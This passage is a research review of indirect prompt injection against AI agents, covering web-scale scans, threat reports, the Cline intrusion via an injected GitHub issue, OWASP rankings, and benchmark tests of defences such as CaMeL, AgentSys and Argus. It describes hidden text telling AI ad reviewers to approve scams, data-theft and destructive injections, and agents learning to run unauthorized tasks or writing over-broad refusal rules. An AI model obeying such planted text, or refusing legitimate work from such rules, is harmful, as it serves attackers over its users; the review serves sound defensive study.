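In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of injections. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search returned 27,860 matches. After they reviewed these and removed tutorials, news stories and code samples, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers,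 for a total of 15,387.

The number of people involved is probably far smaller than the number of injections. The Common Crawl injections came from only 285 hosts, and site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Across all sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, which suggests a single operator or shared software.

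The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
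| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 that sought data, nine asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets.

None of the categories covers forbidden content. The closest is a group of 32 injections, on five hosts, that told the model to drop its constraints. Khodayari and colleagues report "jailbreak-style language" in 43% of injections, but it usually served another purpose, such as getting nonsense out of a crawler. The 43% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many site owners wanted a model to break its safety rules.

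No category covers attempts to corrupt training either. Some of the copyright notices contain requests that AI developers not train on the page. But an injection can enter training data even if its author didn't intend it to, and developers often build pretraining data from Common Crawl. These injections seem unlikely to do much harm there. Nearly half of those in Common Crawl were in headers, technical information sent along with a page, which developers normally discard when they extract the text. Most of the others give a command without showing a model obeying it, whereas the poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used showed the trigger followed by the unwanted behaviour.

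The choice of search phrases affected these results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but many of the phrases they searched for were commands of that kind. A page that presents a leak as a routine technical step, as Rahman and Kim's most effective pages did, might contain none of the phrases. The scan also missed images, most languages other than English, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

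### Whether the injections work and how long they last

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the page had been reduced to plain text, which removes signs that a passage was hidden. Small models followed the injection in 8.0% of their plain-text runs. The rate was only 0.2% when models received the server's full response, but about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer because the input was too long. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

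Most of these injections contain harmless requests, so refusal training is unlikely to explain their low success rate. In the experiments by Edelman and colleagues, most models nearly always followed harmless planted requests that imitated the user. Few web authors seem to imitate the user in this way. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap in success rates suggests that crude wording is one reason why injections on the web rarely work.

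Khodayari and colleagues describe the injections as highly durable. They checked older copies of the affected pages and found that 93% already had an injection three months earlier, and 66% a year earlier. But this check leaves out injections that had already been removed, because it started from pages that still had one. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Some sites may have shown their automated browser a different page, although the researchers also checked by hand.

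### Other scans and threat reports

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page tried to send agents to another page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it shows was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft methods researchers published in 2025.

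The number of prompt injections that Google classes as malicious, a category covering theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one page in 124,000.

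Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a larger share of hostile injections in the company's own monitoring data. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports that 28.6% of injections sought irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to make an AI moderator approve content it should reject. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, only about 1% of injections contained destructive commands or similar attempts to run code. The percentages describe different populations, because a security company looks for malicious pages, whereas Common Crawl collects pages of every kind.

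The clearest case of fraud reported by Unit 42 is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which it described in December 2025. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, because it can seldom see whether an injection worked. It gives a "critical" rating to a visible line in the copyright footer of a personal website, which it classifies as an attempt to obtain sensitive information. A report by the security company Forcepoint has the same limitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes the report's ten injections as aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, among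 other things. Whether they achieve those aims depends partly on which agents visit the page and what those agents are allowed to do.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on closed forums (covered in August by Underhill, 2026, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, and the tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. The examples are all meant to obtain confidential data, such as financial records, spreadsheets or passwords, and not to produce forbidden content or affect a model's training.

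An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but it doesn't show that the product works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an AI agent would act on the text in one of the PDFs. It also suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt injection because deceiving people still works well. It says most reports of injection still come from researchers rather than from attacks in progress.

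For three of the four products, the injection was in an email, a file or an invitation, none of which would normally appear in Common Crawl. The 13 attempts at data theft found on web pages therefore don't measure how many people are trying to steal data by email.

### The Cline compromise

The best-documented case of an injection leading to a real intrusion involves Cline, a coding agent. The company describes it in its *Post-mortem* (2026). In December 2025, Cline set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands. The agent had no access to the tokens (digital keys) Cline used to publish new versions of its software, but it shared stored files with an automated release process that did. Someone who got the agent to run a program could tamper with those files and obtain the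 tokens through the release process.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful response. After Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for, and was available for about eight hours. Cline says the altered version contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data.

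Cline presents the flaw as the cause but doesn't identify the injection that was used. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found a likely candidate in archived GitHub records. On 28 January, an unknown account had filed an issue whose title contained an injection copied from tests that Khan had run on a public copy of the project. Khan, in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), describes suspicious failures in the release process over the following days, but describes the sorting agent only as the most obvious way in. The flaw and the misuse of the token are confirmed first-hand, but the evidence that one led to the other is strong but circumstantial.

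It is also unclear whether the intruder meant any harm. Bargury thinks the evidence better fits a demonstration by someone hunting for security flaws than a malicious campaign. Still, the intruder put unwanted software on strangers' computers and could have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attack needed a jailbreak. Installing software is ordinary work for a coding agent, and in Khan's tests Claude ran the planted command every time. The confidential data was the publishing token, which leaked through the release process rather than through anything the agent wrote. Checking the agent's own permissions against Willison's three conditions for data theft would not have revealed the risk, because the agent couldn't reach the token directly.

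### OWASP's vote and the incident record

OWASP's 2026 list of risks was the first edition to use incident data as well as expert opinion. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, or 86%, to assign them to a risk. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data couldn't overturn the practitioners' judgement.

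Prompt injection ranked first in the OWASP top ten, as it had in earlier editions, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked second, and the vote closely matched the incident record. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project, says the match was clearest for the third risk, "excessive agency", or giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.

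The weighting explains how injection could stay first. Suppose OWASP scored both the vote and the incident data from 0 to 1 and combined them as

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the maximum incident score would need a vote above 0.67 to rank above it. OWASP's actual scales may differ, but with these weights a strong enough vote can outweigh almost any incident record.

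OWASP argues that the record understates the danger because companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. This is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, since a lack of attacks would produce the same count. Other evidence suggests that defence is only part of the explanation. Defences don't stop people from planting injections, yet the web scans found few attempts at theft. Companies also work hard to prevent disclosure, yet disclosure is common in the record. Researchers have repeatedly got past the defences of major products, so those defences are hardly strong enough to keep nearly every attack out of the databases.

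Another possible explanation is that databases classify injection attacks by their results. This is an inference, not an OWASP finding, but the Cline case shows how it could happen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) names prompt injection in its first sentence. In the copy of the security advisory published as Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the title and opening instead describe the stolen token and altered software. A classifier reading only that text would probably assign the case to supply chain risks, OWASP's fourth entry. The event could also reasonably count as injection, disclosure of a token or excessive agency, so it fits any of the top four entries.

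Results are also easier to see than causes. A company may discover that its data has been stolen without finding the email that started the theft, especially if the email included an instruction for the assistant not to mention it. But classifying incidents by result can't explain the whole disclosure count, because many leaks need no injection. OWASP could estimate how much this practice affects the counts by labelling cause and result separately in a sample of the 6,639 records.

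### Poisoning in the records

Each kind of evidence has different gaps, and all of them are weak on training-data poisoning.

| Evidence | What it misses in general | What it misses about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Web scans | Email, private files, pages behind logins and unfamiliar wording | Whether a developer trained on the page |
| Threat reports | Attacks outside the company's view, and often whether an attack worked | Effects that appear only in a later model |
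| Incident databases | Harm that nobody noticed or reported, and causes that nobody traced | The link between a model's behaviour and its training data |
| Expert votes | How often attacks happen | Known cases against which to check the experts' judgement |

Data and model poisoning is fifth on OWASP's list, according to SC Media. That entry covers poisoning by any route, so its rank is little evidence of how often prompt injection is the source.

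Delay makes such cases especially hard to trace. An injection might enter a web archive in one month, a training set several months later and a released model later still. By then its author may have removed it from the page. When Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections again after three months, about a third had apparently been removed. The archive would still have a copy, but an investigator would need to know what to search for and whether the developer had used that part of the archive. Without that information, a database would probably record only that a model had given a false answer or written insecure code.

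## Tests of defences at each step

Tests of defences can show how the attacks are connected. If a measure stops data theft but not jailbreaks, the two attacks depend on different conditions. Most tests measure the task success rate as well as the attack success rate, so they also show how much a defence reduces the system's ability to do its task. Results on fixed attacks may overstate how well a defence works, because the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* did much worse against attackers who adapted.

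### Training models to ignore injected text

A developer can fine-tune a model on examples in which the right response to planted text is to carry on with the user's task. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method of this kind, trains a model to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, argue that such models learn to recognise familiar attacks and do badly against new ones. Their method has the model learn from its own mistakes, in four steps:

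1. The researchers take records of an agent doing its job properly and insert planted instructions into some of the tool results.
2. The model in training proposes three actions at each step, some of which may follow the planted instruction.
3. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a passage of reasoning that restates the user's goal, points out the injection and explains why the correct action is better than the proposed ones.
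4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce that reasoning and then the correct action.

The finished training set had 3,698 records. The table shows results on AgentDojo, with task success measured when nobody was attacking.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.59% | 1.26% | 27.84% | 37.11% |
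| Qwen3 8B | 16.97% | 1.05% | 60.82% | 51.55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.85% | 0.84% | 57.73% | 50.52% |

Both Qwen3 models lost between 7 and 9 percentage points in task performance, although Wang, Li and colleagues say that the method preserves it. Llama may have improved because it was poor at using tools and learned how from the training records.

Meta-SecAlign did slightly better than the new method on Llama against these fixed attacks, with an attack success rate of 0.95%. But an automated attacker that practised against each model on another benchmark eventually succeeded more than 60% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and less than 20% of the time against the new method. Its final success rate was 17.0% against Qwen3 8B trained with the new method, and 65.0% against a version whose training left out the comparison with the model's own mistakes. The protection also depends on the model reasoning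 before it acts. Switching reasoning off raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo for Qwen3 8B from 1.05% to 14.33%.

*SecOPD* (2026), one of the other training methods in development, grades each token of a reply separately because part of a reply can serve the user while another part serves the attacker.

None of this training teaches a model to refuse a forbidden request from its own user, and Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test such requests. *INFUSE* tested whether filters designed to catch unsafe conversation also stop injections. On a set of cases where attacks usually worked, about 44% of injections still succeeded against these filters, so protection against jailbreaks carried over poorly to injections. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

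Extra instructions are also an unreliable defence. Kashyap and colleagues tried two versions with GPT-5.1, and attacks still succeeded more than 96% of the time. When Wen and colleagues marked untrusted text for GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 30.66% to 35.22%.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design of CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. Another reads the untrusted material but has no tools. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. This design doesn't rely on a model to recognise injections.

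For the supplier's email, the planning model would decide to fetch the messages, have them summarised and show the result. The planted paragraph would reach only the model without tools, so it couldn't add a step that looks up a customer. It could still get a false bank account number into the summary. The design also makes some legitimate work harder, because the planning model can't change its plan in response to what a document says.

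Wen and colleagues built AgentSys, which gives the agent more freedom. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies what information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent then reads the raw result and returns only those items. The worker can call tools too, but a language model first checks any call that would change or send something. This checker receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but never the untrusted text. If it rejects a call, another model removes anything in the tool result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

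Wen and colleagues compared these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections, and IsolateGPT runs each application in its own closed environment.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| PIGuard | 0.85% | 43.33% | 16.38% |
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.25% | 6.39% |
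| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

AgentSys's gain in task success when there is no attack is less than one of the benchmark's 97 tasks, so it is safe to conclude only that the defence did not reduce task success here. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

Tests that removed parts of AgentSys showed that separation provides most of its security, while the checker and cleaning step recover lost usefulness. Separation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%, but task success fell to 56.10%. With the checker and cleaning step but no separation, attack success was 8.62%.

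The main agent accepts any correctly formatted reply, so a text field such as a name or subject line can still contain an injected instruction. An automated attacker that revised its attempts raised the attack success rate to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks. These rates are low, but the test used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the researchers were testing their own system.

Papers disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that performance stays comparable, whereas in the test by Wen and colleagues it fell by more than half. When Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4o mini on attacks they had generated, it reduced attack success from 45% to 5%, but task success under attack also fell from 70% to 32.5%. With the much stronger GPT-5.1, Kashyap and colleagues saw task success drop from 98.4% to 77.0%. Models that plan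 better may lose less performance from having to plan in advance, although these tests used different tasks.

The security results differ even more. CaMeL blocked every attack in the AgentDojo comparison but only 54.8% of attacks in the test by Kashyap and colleagues, where the agent worked through a command line. In 15 of that test's 126 scenarios, the malicious instruction was part of the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. These scenarios can account for at most 15 of the 57 successful attacks. CaMeL may also be harder to apply to an agent that does everything through one general tool than to one with separate tools for mail and banking.

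*CapLite* (2026) shows the trade-off between security and task success more clearly because it removes one component at a time from the same system. One component stops text that the agent has read from supplying the sensitive details of an action. Without it, task success rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The component therefore improved security but accounted for part of the system's loss in task success.

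### Limiting what an agent can do

Any program that opens a file or contacts a server has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Argus, the defence built by Kashyap and colleagues, works at the kernel level, so the wording of an injection matters less. It records the user's request and uses a language model to list the files and servers named in it. The agent can work freely in its own folder and contact a short list of approved servers. If the agent tries to send data anywhere else, or to change or delete files outside the permitted folders, Argus holds the action until the action has been checked against the request.

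Argus also marks any program that reads a sensitive file, such as a password store, along with any program that receives data from it. Marked programs lose their automatic permission to contact the approved servers. A second language model decides unclear cases. When Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can find another way to finish the task.

Kashyap and colleagues ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any of the five runs worked.

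| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Task success without Argus | Task success with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is approximate because its two attack rates can't come from the same number of scenarios (97.3% is consistent with 111 scenarios and 38.9% with 126). Argus raised a false alarm in 27.9% of GLM-5.2's ordinary runs, but few tasks failed as a result because the agent could usually continue.

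A defence like Argus works better against some forms of data theft than others, so the results by type of attack are more informative than the averages. With Argus running, for every model, at least 73.3% of attacks failed when they involved running commands, stealing credentials or leaking diagnostic logs. For the three models other than Opus 4.7, only 20% to 46.7% failed when they worked through ordinary files, web pages or searches. Reading a password file and then contacting an unknown server is unusual behaviour, but a leak through a web search looks much like the search the user asked for.

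Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's training and attacks that use only permitted actions, such as writing false content in a file that the user asked the agent to edit. A threatening letter in a summary would be a similar case. It might also be hard to stop an office assistant from sending stolen data through its normal mail service, because at the kernel level this would be a connection that the assistant is supposed to make.

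### Defences in systems that keep learning

An attacker can use an injection to make a defence block legitimate requests too. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a defence that examines an agent's harmful actions and writes new security rules in response. After one successful injection, it wrote a rule that was too broad and began refusing legitimate requests, such as adding a member to a group. It still blocked the original attack, and the refusals became less common with ordinary use. The poisoning worked only if the agent followed the injection, since otherwise the defence had no harmful action to examine.

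An agent's resistance can also decline without any attack on its training. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), users asked an agent to complete a task described in a document, then praised the result. The agent learned from this feedback, either by writing skills or through reinforcement learning. In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary, but a stranger had put a similar task in the document.

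Learned skills raised average attack success by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning raised it by 3.0 to 39.3 points. Attack success against one model rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after only 12 practice sessions. The agents had learned to carry out tasks found in documents, but not that this was acceptable only because the user had permitted it. Marking tool results as untrusted roughly halved attack success.

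In a test with one model, Wang, Liu and colleagues added sessions in which the document contained a task the user hadn't authorised and the agent was praised for not doing it. Attack success fell from 35.8% to 5.8%. Adding the same number of sessions with no task in the document left it at 35.0%. The choice of sessions can therefore matter more than their number, and the results of a security test before deployment may no longer apply to an agent that has kept learning.

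### Assuming that injection will sometimes succeed

OWASP's 2026 list supports the advice of Brodt and colleagues to assume that an attacker's text will reach the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list recommends designing the surrounding system to assume that an injection will eventually get past the model, and restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach. OWASP also advises developers to give agents fewer tools and permissions. SC Media reports that OWASP recommends assuming outsiders can discover hidden text such as system prompts, and keeping passwords and access tokens out of it.

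One reason to limit an agent's actions is that even the most resistant models occasionally follow an injection, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of firms. Limits also protect against injections that nobody has thought of yet, as long as those injections lead to an action the limits cover. Training and filters can't guarantee this, because both depend on recognising the injected text.

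The usual objection to such limits is that they make agents less useful. Brodt and colleagues concede this, concluding that "strong prevention comes at the cost of usability". They based this conclusion on ratings of 21 kinds of defence, not measurements of task success. They say that every preventive defence significantly reduces usability, but they classify only three as preventive, and they describe one of those as having anything from a low to a high effect on usability, depending on its rules.

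The loss of task success varied with the design. CaMeL reduced task success by 21 percentage points in one test and 34 in another, and IsolateGPT left an agent able to do almost nothing. Argus reduced task success by less than one point on average but also stopped far fewer attacks than CaMeL did on AgentDojo. AgentSys came closest to stopping attacks without reducing task success, though only on the benchmarks its designers chose.

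How much usefulness to give up depends on what a failure would cost. Wen and colleagues combine the two rates into one score:

quality = task success × (100 − attack success) ÷ 100

The undefended agent scores 63.54 × 69.34 ÷ 100 = 44.06, and CaMeL scores 29.97. By this measure CaMeL is worse than no defence, even though it stopped every attack. That ranking might be reasonable for an assistant that finds restaurants. But a hospital would probably consider one stolen set of records much worse than one unfinished task, and the formula cannot reflect that difference.

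Like Willison's three conditions for data theft, limits on actions do little about jailbreaks or training-data poisoning.

### Records of origin and withheld session logs

A system can record where each piece of stored text came from and use that to decide how much to trust it. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested this in an agent's memory. When the memory ignored origin and kept whatever seemed useful, injections succeeded nearly 80% of the time. When it took origin into account, no injections succeeded in tests with two to fifteen poisoned entries. An attacker who could forge the origin of fifteen entries succeeded 30% of the time.

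Such a test can be too easy when the poisoned text is the only text from outside, because the "untrusted" label then identifies the poison perfectly. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) therefore also gives this label to some harmless memories. In a separate condition, it gives the label to memories that contain the right answer, to measure how much useful information the defence suppresses.

For training data, support for records of origin still comes mostly from argument rather than tests. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes signed records that link a finished model to its datasets, with a digital fingerprint of the data published before training starts. This would reveal later tampering, but not a planted email that was already in a session when the developer took the fingerprint. Truong-Le and colleagues point out more generally that records of origin improve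 transparency but don't by themselves show that a system behaves safely. Against injected poison, the records may be most useful afterwards, when an investigator who has found a bad session needs to know which models were trained on it.

Other defences check the training process or its data. *PoTS* (2025) proposes verifying the steps of training to detect backdoors. *SCOUT* (2025) screens fine-tuning data by measuring how strongly each token pushes a model towards a particular classification. The method worked on standard tests and on triggers made of ordinary medical vocabulary, but *SCOUT* leaves text-generating tasks and adaptive attackers to future work. For records of agents at work, the best evidence is still the test by Boisvert and colleagues, in which four guardrail models missed much or all of the poison.

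A developer could avoid the problem in the supplier's email by not training on customers' sessions, although poison could still arrive through web pages or through agents that the developer runs to produce training data. A less drastic rule would exclude only sessions in which the agent read outside text. No published test appears to measure how much either rule would reduce poisoning or how much worse the next model would be. When Das and colleagues tried the equivalent rule for memory, few thefts succeeded, but the assistant lost useful facts. Work by Wang, Liu and colleagues suggests that excluding sessions could backfire if it removes those in which an agent correctly ignored a planted task.

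### Which defences have been tested against which attacks

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, whether or not the defence worked. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect the stated result but no direct test. AgentDojo mixes data theft with other unauthorised actions, so its results are only partly about disclosure.

| Defence | Jailbreak | Disclosure | Training-data poisoning |
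|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Tested: stops familiar requests, but text that imitates a trusted source often gets through | Tested: helps when the request looks harmful | Untested |
| Training to ignore injected text | Untested for users' own requests | Tested: large reduction, smaller against adaptive attackers | Argued: an agent that ignores planted text produces fewer bad examples |
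| Separating untrusted text from planning (CaMeL, AgentSys) | Argued: no protection from a user's own request | Tested: almost complete on AgentDojo, much weaker for CaMeL on a command line | Untested |
| Kernel-layer limits (Argus) | Argued: no control over what a reply says | Tested: strong for stolen credentials, weak for leaks through web pages and searches | Untested, and outside its stated scope |
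| Screening training records | Untested | Untested | Tested: guardrail models missed much or all of the poison |
| Records of origin | Untested | Tested in agent memory: blocked all thefts when labels followed the text everywhere | Argued: exposes later tampering and helps trace affected models |
| Withholding session logs from training | Untested | Untested | Argued: closes one route, at an unknown cost to the next model |
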